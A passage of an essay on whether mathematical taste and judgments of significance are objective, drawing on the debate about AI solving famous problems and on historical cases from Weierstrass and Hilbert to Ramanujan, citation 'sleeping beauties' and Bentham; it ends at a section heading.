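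AI has made the role of priority more controversial. In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists objected to AI companies treating famous problems as benchmarks. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), describes solving problems as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that understanding is the goal but adds that what counts as understanding has changed before and will change again.

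Zibrowius (2026), in *Disgusted by AI?*, calls the profession's devotion to understanding a "feel-good fairy-tale". He argues that mathematicians have always cared most about who proves a theorem first. They get jobs and grants for new proofs, but only compliments for explaining old ones. He says they worry that a rival will publish first, not that a colleague can't follow their arguments. One eminent mathematician told him about working through the summer holidays to publish a construction from an AI model, because anyone else could get it by asking the same question. In his view, AI companies have only taken the existing culture to its extreme.

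The work a profession rewards may differ from the work its members value. In *Only Anatevka*, Sussman (2026) blames many of the complaints about AI on a mismatch between the values mathematicians profess and the incentives they have set up. A petition had warned that AI results may force mathematicians to abandon projects that would have brought additional insights, and Sussman asks who would be forcing them. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want to change the incentives so that hiring depends less on publication records and more on talks, discussion and mentoring.

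Such a mismatch is easy to explain, because a committee can check a paper's date much more easily than it can measure how much the paper helped anyone understand. But Zibrowius's evidence also covers what mathematicians worry about and do, as well as what they are rewarded for, so it counts against the idea that they value understanding most. Selberg, however, won his Fields Medal partly for a new proof of a known theorem, which doesn't fit the claim that only new theorems count.

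The desire to be first also can't fully explain which problems mathematicians choose, though it helps explain how they behave once they have chosen one. Nobody races to be the first to add two particular long numbers. People compete over theorems they already think are important, and editors reject plenty of papers that are both new and correct.

### What would count as a mistake?

Judgments of significance can be shown to be mistaken. If they couldn't, agreement about them would be no better than a shared fashion. Gowers's view of Ramsey's problem, for example, could have turned out wrong, because it included a prediction about what a solution would need. Mathematicians can also overlook a problem's significance. Anyone who thought in 1800 that Fermat's last theorem would never lead anywhere was mistaken, even if that seemed reasonable at the time.

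Mathematicians can sometimes spot a mistaken judgment right away. A referee may praise a theorem about a large class of objects, and then someone shows that the class has just one member. Or an expert may rate a paper highly because of a famous name on it and change their mind when they see it without the name, which means they were at least partly judging the author.

These tests work only if people say in advance what would count against their judgments. Suppose someone calls a problem important, then treats a quick solution as proof that it was fruitful and a century of failure as proof that it was deep. No outcome could show that they were wrong. Journals could avoid this by asking experts to add a prediction to each quick opinion, such as whether mathematicians in other fields will use the method within ten years. They would also need to follow up on rejected papers, since publication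 in a top journal brings a result more attention.

Some disagreements would remain after every such test. A theory-builder and a problem-solver might agree about everything two theorems have led to and will lead to, and still disagree about which matters more. One of them could be wrong only if there is a correct way to weigh a new theory against a solved problem, and neither Tao nor Gowers offers one.

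## What do changes in mathematical taste show about its objectivity?

Whole communities of mathematicians have changed their minds about what is worth doing, even though a theory-builder and a problem-solver may never agree on which of two theorems matters more. How those communities changed is evidence about what taste responds to. If some mathematics is objectively better than the rest, mathematicians should come to agree as they learn more, and should reverse a judgment mainly because somebody has proved something new. If taste is fashion, it should change even without new proofs. If taste depends on a community's particular history, groups with little contact should go on valuing different things, however much each of them learns.

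Convergence might only reflect what human minds have in common, but it would suggest that taste responds to something more stable than local custom.

### Curves without slopes

In 1872 Karl Weierstrass presented a curve that is unbroken but has no slope at any point. One example is the sum

cos(π*x*) + ½ cos(13π*x*) + ¼ cos(169π*x*) + …

Each wave is half as high as the one before but 13 times as frequent, so it is 6.5 times as steep. The heights shrink fast enough to keep the curve continuous, but Weierstrass proved that it has no derivative anywhere.

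The usual evidence that continuous functions without derivatives appalled mathematicians is a letter from Charles Hermite to Thomas Stieltjes, dated 20 May 1893. Hermite wrote that he turned away "with fright and horror" from this "lamentable plague". Catherine Goldstein's *Un arithméticien contre l'arithmétisation* puts the letter in context. Hermite had just found some elegant series, but their higher derivatives made no sense. "I turn away" meant that he was changing the subject, and in the same sentence he congratulated Stieltjes on a continued fraction. Hermite's letters are full of jokes and exaggeration, and in 1880 he had called some of Weierstrass's strange series marvellous.

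Some of Hermite's reservations about the new mathematics had little to do with its content. He was a conservative Catholic who opposed the French republic, and Goldstein notes that he mocked non-Euclidean geometry as modern progress at a time when the Church was fighting modernism.

Henri Poincaré's complaint is easier to verify, because he published it in 1899 and again in *Science and Method* (1908). He wrote that logic sometimes creates monsters. In his view, people used to invent functions for a practical purpose, but now they invented them to show up the faulty reasoning of earlier mathematicians, and "we shall never get anything else out of them". He was writing mainly about teaching, but he was also making a prediction, and it was wrong. In 1923 Norbert Wiener built a mathematical model of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. Ten years later he proved with Raymond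 Paley and Antoni Zygmund that a path in this model almost certainly has no slope at any moment. Such paths are now basic to probability theory.

New results drove this reversal, as the objective hypothesis predicts. Hermite's standard hardly had to change. He wanted mathematics to be simple, clear and fruitful, and Goldstein shows that fruitfulness could persuade him to value work he would otherwise have disliked. These functions turned out to be more fruitful than he or Poincaré had reason to expect.

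### The theory that died and came back

Hermite also helped to start invariant theory. Parshall (2024), in *A Convergence of Paths*, describes how he, Arthur Cayley and James Joseph Sylvester arrived at it by different but intersecting routes in the early 1850s. To see what an invariant is, take *ax*² + *bxy* + *cy*² and replace *x* with *x* + *y*. The coefficients become *a*, 2*a* + *b* and *a* + *b* + *c*, but *b*² − 4*ac* stays the same, because

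(2*a* + *b*)² − 4*a*(*a* + *b* + *c*) = *b*² − 4*ac*.

In 1868 Paul Gordan proved that, for expressions in two variables, a finite list of invariants is enough to build all the others, and his proof showed how to calculate the list. In 1888 Hilbert proved that a finite list exists for any number of variables, but his proof did not produce one. In modern terms, he showed that anyone who keeps choosing polynomials that the earlier choices can't generate must eventually run out of them, but his argument gives no limit on how many choices that could take.

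Gordan supposedly responded to Hilbert's proof, "This is not mathematics, it is theology." In *Algebra 1 versus Algebra 2*, Corfield (2007) summarises Colin McLarty's research on the story. The earliest source McLarty had found was a 1914 obituary of Gordan by his friend Max Noether. In Felix Klein's version, Gordan later added that even theology has its uses, and simplified Hilbert's argument himself. Gordan thought Hilbert's paper wasn't ready to publish, but he supported the proof, and Hilbert said he had found it with Gordan's "stimulating help". Their disagreement was therefore mostly about the clarity of the paper, rather than a clash between old and new mathematical tastes.

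The main dispute over such proofs came in the 1920s, when L. E. J. Brouwer and Hermann Weyl proposed stricter rules for saying that something exists. John von Neumann (1947), in *The Mathematician*, estimated that the rules would invalidate or greatly complicate half of modern mathematics. Many mathematicians admitted that the critics had a point, but very few changed how they worked. After Kurt Gödel ended the hope of proving the old system safe, most kept using it anyway because its results were elegant and useful. Von Neumann wrote that his own views on mathematical truth had changed three times, "humiliatingly easily".

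Invariant theory declined after Hilbert's work. Buchsbaum recalls in *Hilbert Revisited* that when he was a student, people said Hilbert's 1890 paper had killed it. The paper answered the central question by proving that a finite list of generating invariants exists, but it did not show how to find the list, so much work remained. Charles Fisher's *The death of a mathematical theory* (1966) used the theory as a case study in the sociology of knowledge, though a reviewer objected that the paper contained no sociology and misunderstood the mathematics. A subject can die because nobody trains students in it, regardless of its mathematical value.

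Kung and Rota (1984) wrote that invariant theory was back "at the forefront of mathematics". They credited modern algebra, which had developed while the theory was out of favor, and more recently combinatorics. Rota later claimed in *What is invariant theory, really?* (2001) that only one other theory had influenced mathematics as deeply, though he was hardly neutral after spending years reviving the subject. Still, the theory returned because mathematicians had better tools, which fits the objective hypothesis. Its decline looks more like fashion, because it went further than Hilbert's theorem justified.

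### Combinatorics and Bourbaki

Combinatorics had low status for much of the twentieth century. In a passage quoted in a comment on Corfield's post, Rota remembered a "visceral and widespread hatred" of lattice theory, the algebra of certain orderings, from about 1940 to 1979. He also wrote that algebra with roots in geometry and number theory had a far better pedigree than algebra with roots in combinatorics. His account is better evidence than the remark often attributed to the topologist J. H. C. Whitehead, that combinatorics is the slums of topology, which is hearsay.

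That ranking suited the most influential mathematicians in France. From the mid-1930s, a group writing under the name Nicolas Bourbaki set out to rebuild mathematics from a few general structures. Its treatise proceeded from the general to the particular and included little combinatorics or probability. One member, Jean Dieudonné, wanted schools to take the same approach. His published lecture of 1959 contains the slogan "Euclid must go!", while "Death to triangles!" comes from people's recollections.

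Computers did much to raise the standing of combinatorics by creating demand for theories of networks and algorithms. So did theorems that other mathematicians could not ignore, such as the one by Endre Szemerédi, who won the Abel Prize in 2012. June Huh won a Fields Medal in 2022 for bringing ideas from algebraic geometry into combinatorics, work that even someone with Bourbaki's tastes should admire.

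The reaction against Bourbaki was only partial. In 1997 the Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold told an audience in Paris that mathematics is a part of physics, and schools had by then largely abandoned the reforms Dieudonné wanted. In 2006 Wendelin Werner became the first probabilist to win a Fields Medal, partly for his work on Brownian motion. But Bourbaki's definitions are still in the textbooks. Mathematicians kept the part of the programme that helped them prove things and dropped much of its ranking of subjects. If their taste were only fashion, they would not have been so selective. However, some subjects were ranked low for decades in France, where Bourbaki was strongest, which suggests that a powerful group can sustain a local taste for a long time.

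### What went wrong in Italy

Around 1900, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and later Francesco Severi led a celebrated school of geometry in Italy that classified algebraic surfaces, which are shapes defined by polynomial equations. Castelnuovo compared their method to an experimental science. They imagined many surfaces and sorted them into two groups, one for well-behaved surfaces and one for exceptions. Then they guessed what the two groups had in common, tested the guess on new examples, and finally looked for a proof.

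Enriques sometimes felt no need for a proof. According to *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2022), a student once told him on a walk that he couldn't see why a statement was true. Enriques pointed his stick at a little dog on a window sill and said it was as if the student couldn't see the dog.

The method failed badly on one theorem, which gives the dimension of a space associated with each surface. *Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2023) traces the dispute. Enriques published a proof in 1904 and Severi another in 1905, but in 1921 Severi pointed out that both relied on the same unjustified assumption. Further attempts in 1938 and 1942 also failed, and the argument continued after Enriques died in 1946. *Francesco Severi* (2018) describes how the dispute turned bitter and how the two men also quarrelled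 over textbooks and a seat in the national academy. At a congress in Amsterdam in 1954, two members of Bourbaki, Pierre Samuel and André Weil, interrupted Severi so often that he could not finish his talk.

The Italian school's main failure was a lack of rigour, though its fall can look like a defeat for a taste for intuition. Later mathematicians still admired its classification of surfaces and shared its preference for algebraic proofs of algebraic facts. Poincaré had given a sound proof of the disputed theorem in 1910, but he used analysis, and Enriques and Severi wanted an algebraic proof. David Mumford finally gave one in the 1960s, using tools that Alexander Grothendieck had developed. Mumford thought Enriques had had the right ideas but no way to define them precisely. The collapse therefore shows how results can overturn a community's standard of proof, but it is weaker evidence about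 the community's judgment of what was worth proving.

### Learning to like what works

McAllister, in *Mathematical Beauty and the Evolution of the Standards of Mathematical Proof*, offers a general explanation of how taste changes, which he calls the aesthetic induction. He developed it for physics, arguing that scientists find a property beautiful roughly in proportion to the past success of theories that had it. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, had succeeded with theories that let them picture what was happening, and they thought such theories beautiful. Many physicists were later repelled by quantum mechanics, which offered no such picture. As it kept succeeding, the objections faded and some physicists began to find it beautiful.

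McAllister conjectures that mathematicians' tastes change in the same way. His evidence is that people once found negative, irrational and imaginary numbers repulsive and came to like them as they proved useful. Hermite partly supports this, writing in 1880 that mathematicians had adopted negative and imaginary quantities despite "the most legitimate repugnance".

McAllister's model also led him to expect that computer proofs would become as acceptable as quantum theory. Mathematicians have traditionally admired proofs they could grasp all at once, and nobody can grasp the computer proof of the four-colour theorem that way. Fifty years after that proof appeared, mathematicians accept the result but still complain about the proof. One theorem is weak evidence, though, and AI will provide a better test. If the model is right and famous problems keep being solved by proofs that nobody can grasp,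 mathematicians should slowly come to find such proofs attractive.

The model is less convincing in mathematics than in physics, where experiments measure a theory's success regardless of whether anyone finds it beautiful. Mathematicians can measure success by counting solved problems, but taste helped decide which problems to count. The model also needs to specify which property is credited with the success, since a group of successful proofs may share several, such as their length, their use of algebra and the nationality of the mathematicians who wrote them. In *Beauty in science*, Montano (2013) finds anomalies and inconsistencies in the model and proposes a revised version.

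Others deny that the underlying standard changes. The mathematician Seymour Papert, in *The Mathematical Unconscious*, reports that Poincaré thought people were born with or without a sense of mathematical beauty. Blåsjö applies his single definition, that we can grasp a beautiful proof as a whole, to several periods of history. On these views, taste seems to change because people meet new mathematics or understand it better. This explains well why imaginary numbers became easier to accept once people could picture them as points in a plane, but it is a weaker explanation for the hatred of lattice theory, which was not especially hard to understand.

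McAllister thinks we project beauty onto mathematics, but that what we find beautiful depends on which kinds of work have had real success. If he is right, taste is a somewhat outdated guide to what works. His model also predicts that two communities with different successes would have different tastes until they learned of each other's work, and that new results can reverse a community's taste.

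### Mathematics far from its sources

Success can correct taste only if some of that success comes from outside the subject. Von Neumann thought that most mathematical ideas begin in experience, and that mathematicians then develop them for almost entirely aesthetic reasons. He warned that a subject far from this source may become "more and more purely aestheticizing", follow the line of least resistance and split into "a multitude of insignificant branches". He compared this to a classical style turning baroque, and thought the only remedy was new ideas from experience.

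Von Neumann made exceptions for subjects whose neighbours have closer links to experience, and for those whose practitioners have exceptionally good taste. Either kind may be safe. The second exception makes the warning hard to test, because anyone can explain a healthy abstract subject by saying that its leaders had good taste. He also gave no examples of degeneration, which he said would be too technical, but he did give two examples that count against the warning. Mathematicians developed differential geometry and group theory with no application in mind, and physicists later found both very useful, one after a decade and the other after a century.

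Peter Woit, in *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*, thinks von Neumann's warning describes string theory, a branch of physics that has had little guidance from experiments. Woit is a long-standing critic of string theory, and many physicists would disagree. In the comments on the post, the mathematician Peter Shor suggests a check that doesn't require experiments. He looks for cases where a theorem from one field turns out to be exactly the tool another field needs, which is almost the only sure sign he can think of that the work was worthwhile. Von Neumann's first exception relies on the same kind of contact between fields. Both suggest that taste is most likely to become mere fashion in a group that has no contact with other fields.

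### An isolated tradition in Japan

The history of mathematics in Japan comes close to this experiment. The country's rulers severely restricted foreign contact from the 1630s to the 1850s, and Japanese mathematicians developed a tradition now called *wasan*. It grew out of Chinese mathematics, and some European work arrived in Chinese translation, but its practitioners had almost no exchange with mathematicians in Europe.

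Japanese and European mathematicians still found some of the same things. The equations *ax* + *by* = 0 and *cx* + *dy* = 0 have a solution other than *x* = *y* = 0 exactly when *ad* − *bc*, the simplest example of a determinant, is 0. Seki Takakazu was using larger determinants to eliminate unknowns in 1683, ten years before Gottfried Leibniz described them in a letter. Seki and Jacob Bernoulli also independently discovered the numbers that appear in formulas for sums such as 1⁵ + 2⁵ + … + *n*⁵. Their books were published posthumously, Seki's in 1712 and Bernoulli's in 1713. Ajima Naonobu, who died in 1798, worked on fitting three touching circles into a triangle before Gian Francesco Malfatti made the problem famous in Europe in 1803.

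These matches suggest that some ideas are valuable to anyone who gets far enough in mathematics. Determinants, for example, are hard to avoid when solving systems of equations. But historians notice the *wasan* results that already have European names, so a list of matches exaggerates how similar the traditions were.

The standards of *wasan* mathematicians remained quite different from European ones. They seldom derived theorems from axioms, which had been the European model since Euclid. They hung painted wooden tablets in shrines and temples, and these often showed an intricate arrangement of touching circles with an answer but no proof. To a modern eye, some of these problems look baroque in von Neumann's sense, but their makers might have seen as little point in a long chain of lemmas.

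After two centuries, the two traditions shared some discoveries but still disagreed about what good mathematics looks like, as path dependence predicts. We can't tell whether longer contact would have led them to agree, because in 1872 the Japanese government ordered schools to teach Western mathematics. *Wasan* soon died out, but not because all its practitioners had decided that Western mathematics was better.

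### When agreement and disagreement are evidence

Enriques and Severi argued for decades about a question that had a right answer. Disagreement alone therefore can't show that a question of taste has no right answer. Some people may lack information, as Poincaré did about Brownian motion. Disagreement counts against objectivity when people know the same mathematics, understand each other's reasons and still can't find a mistake on either side. The dispute between theory-builders and problem-solvers may be like this.

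Agreement can mislead too. Geometers accepted the proofs of 1904 and 1905 for about fifteen years, and they stopped only because Severi could point to the gap. A shared taste has no proof to check, so a mistaken consensus about what is worth doing could last much longer. A consensus can also form without anyone being persuaded, for example if a department hires only people who already dislike combinatorics.

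The history of reversals in mathematical taste is a biased sample, because we know that invariant theory was worth reviving only because somebody revived it. An equally good subject that was abandoned for lack of students would look like one that deserved to be abandoned. British and Chinese mathematicians agree about beauty because of shared training, which they have partly because governments replaced older traditions. No living school of *wasan*, the traditional mathematics of Japan, remains to rank the same proofs.

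## Does later usefulness show that a judgment of significance was right?

Mathematicians no longer have an isolated tradition for comparison, but they can still test a judgment of significance by waiting to see what the idea makes possible, which other people may discover decades or centuries later. Consensus can keep a subject fashionable even if it is mistaken, but it can't make a planet follow a particular curve. Success in describing the physical world is therefore better evidence of significance than agreement is, provided we also count the ideas that never succeeded.

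### Ideas that had to wait

An ellipse is the closed curve you get by slicing through a cone at a slant. Around 200 BC Apollonius of Perga wrote eight books about such curves, and he thought some of the theorems were worth having for their proofs alone. About 1,800 years later, Johannes Kepler tried to fit an orbit for Mars to Tycho Brahe's observations. His best circular orbit was wrong by up to 8 minutes of arc, which was more than the error in Tycho's measurements. In 1609 Kepler published his finding that the orbit is an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. He could calculate with ellipses because Greek geometers had already worked out their properties. But Apollonius had never claimed that planets move in ellipses, so Kepler's success is little evidence either way about whether the proofs were worth having for their own sake.

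Bernhard Riemann came closer to predicting how people would use his work. On a flat plane, a small step of d*x* east and d*y* north covers a distance d*s*, where d*s*² = d*x*² + d*y*². In a lecture in 1854, Riemann considered spaces with a more general rule, which in two dimensions is

d*s*² = *E* d*x*² + 2*F* d*x* d*y* + *G* d*y*².

*E*, *F* and *G* can vary from place to place, and how they vary determines how the space curves, so the curvature can be worked out without looking at the space from outside. Riemann ended by suggesting that forces might explain the geometry of physical space. In 1912 Albert Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann pointed him to this geometry. In the theory that Einstein completed in 1915, ten such coefficients describe gravity in four-dimensional space-time. The theory accounted for a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 seconds of arc per century, which Newton's theory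 had left unexplained.

Hermann Grassmann, a German schoolteacher, had much less luck with his contemporaries. His book of 1844 introduced an algebra in which swapping two factors changes the sign, so *uv* = −*vu* and *uu* = 0. If *u* is a step east and *v* a step north, then

(3*u* + *v*)(*u* + 2*v*) = 6*uv* + *vu* = 5*uv*,

and 5 is the area of the parallelogram with those two sides. Hardly anyone read the book, and the publisher pulped about 600 copies. Around 1900 Élie Cartan based a new form of calculus on the same rule. Physicists now use it for electrons, because swapping two electrons changes the sign of their joint state. If both were in the same state, the result would be zero, which is why no two electrons can share one.

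Admired ideas get more attention and so tend to find more uses, but that can't explain Grassmann's success, because the experts of 1844 overlooked his work. For the same reason, his success doesn't show that those experts were good judges of significance.

Early in 1920, three months before he died, Srinivasa Ramanujan wrote to Hardy about what he called mock theta functions. One of them begins

*f*(*q*) = 1 + *q*/(1 + *q*)² + *q*⁴/((1 + *q*)²(1 + *q*²)²) + …

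Ordinary theta functions have a strong symmetry. If we write *q* as *e*^(2*πiτ*), replacing *τ* with −1/*τ* changes them in a simple way. Ramanujan thought his new functions entered mathematics "as beautifully" as the ordinary ones. But they lacked this symmetry, and his explanation of what they were was very obscure. G. N. Watson proved most of Ramanujan's claims in the 1930s, and cheerfully admitted that people by then regarded the subject as old-fashioned. For one family of the functions, he couldn't find the kind of formula he needed to study their symmetry, and he doubted there was one. George Andrews later found comparable formulas for most of that family.

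Zwegers (2002), in *Mock Theta Functions*, explained how mock theta functions fit into the theory of modular forms, which are functions with a particular kind of symmetry. Adding a fairly simple correction term to a mock theta function restores the symmetry, but the result lacks a technical property that complex analysts normally require. *Properties of Lerch Sums and Ramanujan's Mock Theta Functions* (2018) mentions later connections with number theory and with the physics of quantum black holes. Of these four cases, this one best matches the original judgment, because Ramanujan thought the functions belonged alongside theta functions and Zwegers showed how 82 years later.

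### Hopes that failed

William Rowan Hamilton discovered quaternions in 1843. They extend the complex numbers with three square roots of −1, which obey *i*² = *j*² = *k*² = *ijk* = −1. He compared the importance of his discovery to that of calculus and devoted much of his remaining 22 years to it. In the 1880s Josiah Willard Gibbs and Oliver Heaviside took two pieces of the quaternion product, now called the dot product and the cross product, and used them separately. Most physicists preferred this simpler system of vectors, and by the early twentieth century few used quaternions.

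Then in the 1980s programmers began using quaternions in computer graphics. A quaternion stores a rotation in four numbers, where a matrix needs nine, and makes it easy to turn an object smoothly from one orientation to another. Someone assessing Hamilton's judgment in 1910 would have called quaternions a failure, while today we would call them useful, though far less important than calculus.

Catastrophe theory had a faster rise and fall. In the 1960s and 1970s René Thom classified the ways in which a gradual change in conditions can cause a sudden jump. In one of his models, a system settles at a stable solution of

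*x*³ − 3*x* + *b* = 0.

When *b* is 0, the system can rest at *x* = √3, or about 1.73. As *b* rises to 2, this resting point slides down to 1 and disappears, and the system jumps to a new one near −2. Christopher Zeeman applied models of this sort to dog attacks, stock-market crashes and prison riots. In 1977 Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann criticised many of these applications as vague or unsupported, and enthusiasm soon faded. The critics found nothing wrong with Thom's classification, which mathematicians still value and which helps explain the bright curves that light makes in a coffee cup. People were right to judge the theory significant for mathematics, even though it did not transform the social sciences as some had expected.

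### Usefulness in mathematics and in science

Some ideas prove useful within mathematics itself. Take two odd primes, such as 5 and 11. Does any square leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 11? Yes, 16 does. Does any square leave the same remainder as 11 when divided by 5? Yes, 1 does. Under the law of quadratic reciprocity, the two answers agree unless both primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, in which case they differ. Quanta Magazine gives 7 and 11 as a pair whose answers differ. Dividing 11 by 7 leaves 4, which is a square, but no square leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11.

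Carl Friedrich Gauss published the first proof in 1801 and eventually found eight. He called the law the fundamental theorem and thought that new proofs of it would lead to new truths. When he tried to extend the law from squares to higher powers, he had to enlarge the whole numbers to include numbers such as 2 + 3*i*. In 1900 Hilbert made proving the most general law of this kind the ninth problem on his list, and in the 1920s Emil Artin proved a law that includes Gauss's as a special case. Tappenden calls Gauss's instinct "astonishingly accurate" in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*.

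Usefulness in science is a more independent test, because observations can show whether a theory works. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (1960), the physicist Eugene Wigner found it almost miraculous how often mathematics passes this test. He compared physicists to a man with a bunch of keys who keeps opening doors on the first or second try. He thought mathematicians choose their more advanced concepts for the ingenious and beautiful arguments these allow. Nothing in our experience suggests complex numbers, for example, yet quantum mechanics seems to need them.

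If Wigner is right, mathematical taste somehow picks out concepts that fit the physical world. Physicists may instead simply use whatever mathematics they already know. Wigner considered this explanation and replied that the resulting laws are far too accurate. Newton could check his law of gravitation to within about 4%, and it turned out to be accurate to less than a ten-thousandth of one per cent. That is a good reason to think that Newton had found the right mathematics for gravitation, but we can't tell from it how many other concepts there were to choose from. Wigner himself conceded that physics uses only a fraction of mathematical concepts. Mathematicians and physicists also both value simplicity and unity, so we should expect some overlap between the ideas they choose.

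A concept can also be useful in science without being deep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses cicadas that emerge every 13 or 17 years. One explanation is that prime periods reduce how often the cicadas coincide with predators or other cicadas. A 12-year cicada could meet a predator with a four-year cycle every time it emerged, but a 13-year cicada would meet that predator only once in 52 years. Not everyone accepts the explanation, but even if it is correct, it uses only arithmetic that a schoolchild could follow.

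### Is the test circular?

An idea is fruitful if it leads to significant results, but somebody has to decide which results are significant. Tappenden's partial answer is that a result is significant if it helps to answer a "why" question that mathematicians find pressing.

Tappenden applies this to the Legendre symbol, a notation for quadratic reciprocity. For a whole number *n* and an odd prime *p*, the symbol is 0 if *p* divides *n*. Otherwise it is 1 if some square leaves the same remainder as *n* on division by *p*, and −1 if none does. This notation fits the whole law on one line, though it looks like a trick because the definition hides the separate cases that the law used to list. The symbol later turned out to be a special case of a function central to Artin's law, which Tappenden takes as evidence that it was a natural concept all along. He admits that anyone can invent a more general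 function to include a given one, and that most such functions are uninteresting. Artin's is different because it belongs to a theory that connects many fields and explains the link between the two primes.

That still relies on mathematicians' sense of what needs explaining, and a similar difficulty arises in Chris Haufe's 2024 book *Fruitfulness*. Haufe asks how scientists can reasonably commit to an idea that has not yet produced results, which he calls the puzzle of promise. He defines fruitfulness as the unexpected production of several families of solvable problems. But he thinks that whether a method that worked on one problem suits another depends largely on agreement among practitioners. Schindler and Duerr (2025), in *Chris Haufe's Fruitfulness*, object that he says little about what makes a problem solvable or how to find a theory that works. Kuehn (2026), in *Chris Haufe. Fruitfulness*,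 asks whether solutions count because they expand our knowledge or because they keep the research going.

Chess problems show why Kuehn's question matters. A new theme in chess composition can inspire hundreds of good problems, and composers can agree about which are best. That makes the theme fruitful by the standards of chess composition, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to think chess problems are important. A branch of mathematics could likewise be fruitful by its own standards without giving outsiders a reason to think it important.

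Mathematicians have some protection against this. A proof checker can confirm that an idea solved a problem, so taste is needed only to judge whether the problem mattered. If someone else chose the problem beforehand, as Hilbert did with his ninth problem, later admirers of the idea can't pick one to suit it. The evidence is stronger still if the problem comes from a field whose members had no stake in the idea. None of this helps if every field shares a mistaken standard, but such a mistake would have to be far more widespread than a local fashion.

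### The misses that history leaves out

Even if everyone agreed on which results had lasted, the famous cases would be a misleading sample. Suppose mathematicians prove 1,000 results in a decade, and 50 of them turn out to have lasting value. Experts at the time flag 100 of the results as significant, and 30 of those last.

| | Lasting | Not lasting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 70 | 100 |
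| Not flagged | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

These experts are good at their job, since a result they flagged has a 30% chance of lasting, compared with 2.2% for one they passed over. But a historian who writes only about the 50 lasting results will report that the experts recognised 30 of them, and will never mention the 70 they flagged that did not last.

Experts with no judgment could have produced the same history. If they had flagged 600 of the 1,000 results at random, about 30 of the 50 lasting ones would have been among them. The historian would again report 30 successes out of 50, although a flagged result would be no more likely to last than any other. To tell good judges from indiscriminate ones, we need to know how many results they praised in total, and stories about Riemann and Ramanujan don't include that number.

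### Sleeping beauties

Citation records at least include the papers that nobody remembers. Researchers who study them use the term "sleeping beauty" for a paper that attracts little notice for years and then suddenly becomes popular. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured this for 22 million papers. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. For each year up to the peak, they take the gap between the line and the actual number of citations, and divide it by that number (or by 1 if there were none). The sum is the paper's beauty coefficient:

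*B* = Σ (ℓₜ − *c*ₜ) / max(1, *c*ₜ),

where *c*ₜ is the number of citations in year *t* and ℓₜ is the height of the line.

Suppose a paper gets no citations in years 0 to 9 and 20 in year 10. The line rises by 2 a year, so the gaps are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, and *B* is 90. A paper whose citations rose steadily to 20 would score 0. The top 0.1% of papers in the database start at a score of about 90.5, so the first paper falls just short of that group.

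Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and concluded that the phenomenon is not exceptional. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) calls delayed recognition more or less rare. Both can be right, since scores for delayed recognition vary continuously and high ones are uncommon.

Mathematics journals had the fourth-largest share of the top 0.1%, behind general physics, general chemistry and multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature*. The ranking isn't adjusted for the number of papers in each field, so it doesn't show that mathematicians are unusually slow to recognise good work. The highest-scoring mathematics paper, with a score of 1,215, was Norbert Wiener's "The Homogeneous Chaos", which appeared in 1938 and awoke in 2001. Engineers had begun using its method of representing random quantities to calculate how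 uncertainty about a design's inputs affects the design's performance. Jean Leray's 1934 paper on the flow of viscous fluids came second and awoke in 1995.

The results in some of these papers were well known even when the papers were rarely cited. Johan Jensen's 1906 paper on convex functions was supposedly neglected until 2006, but mathematicians had been using Jensen's inequality for generations without citing the original. A low citation count can mean that few people care about a result, or that it is too well known to need a citation.

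Chance can also produce late success. *A mathematical theory of citing* simulates scientists who cite papers at random, and one of the simulated papers goes largely unnoticed for ten years before attracting citations, just as a neglected discovery might. Chance explains the extreme cases less convincingly. When Ke and colleagues reshuffled the citations in a large set of physics papers, the highest score for delayed recognition was only 30, compared with 1,722 in the real data.

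About 80% of the thousand most extreme sleepers across all fields received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. This helps answer the charge of circularity, because most of the people who eventually found these papers useful had not learned their taste from the field that produced them. But citations are a poor measure of significance, since people also cite papers out of habit or to criticise them.

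### Success counts for more than silence

Long neglect is some evidence against an idea. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) cites an earlier study by van Raan, which found that the chance of a deeply neglected paper later attracting attention falls rapidly the longer it has been neglected. But the chance doesn't fall to zero, and anyone who dismissed quaternions in 1910 would have been too hasty.

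Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of significant results find a clear use within fifty years, while only 5% of insignificant ones do. If a result starts with a 50% chance of being significant, finding a use for it raises that chance to 89%, while fifty years without one lowers it only to 39%. A later use is therefore much stronger evidence for a judgment of significance than the lack of one is against it. The lack of a use counts more heavily when the judge made a specific prediction, as Zeeman did when he expected catastrophe theory to explain riots and crashes.

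Even when later usefulness confirms a judgment of significance, it usually does so too late for the person who made the judgment. Riemann had been dead for 49 years when Einstein finished general relativity, and Ramanujan for 82 when Zwegers finished his thesis. Mathematicians can learn from such cases how well their predecessors chose, but they have to develop their own taste mostly from colleagues' opinions and from ideas that prove useful within a career.

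## Can moral judgments be proved right by later events?

People can take as long to accept a moral judgment as a neglected theorem. Around 1785 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote more than sixty pages arguing that the law should not punish sex between men. England then hanged people for it, and Bentham never published the essay. Louis Crompton, who edited the full text as Bentham's *Offences Against One's Self* (1978), called it the first known argument for such a reform in England. In 1967 Parliament legalised sex in private between men over 21 in England and Wales, and most people in Britain now see nothing wrong with sex between men.

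If Bentham was right, he had a moral insight, meaning a correct moral judgment that goes beyond what people already believe. General relativity confirmed the significance of Riemann's geometry, and astronomers could check Einstein's theory against the orbit of Mercury. History may seem to have proved Bentham right in the same way, but it is harder to say what anyone has checked his judgment against.

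### Bentham and the first opponents of slavery

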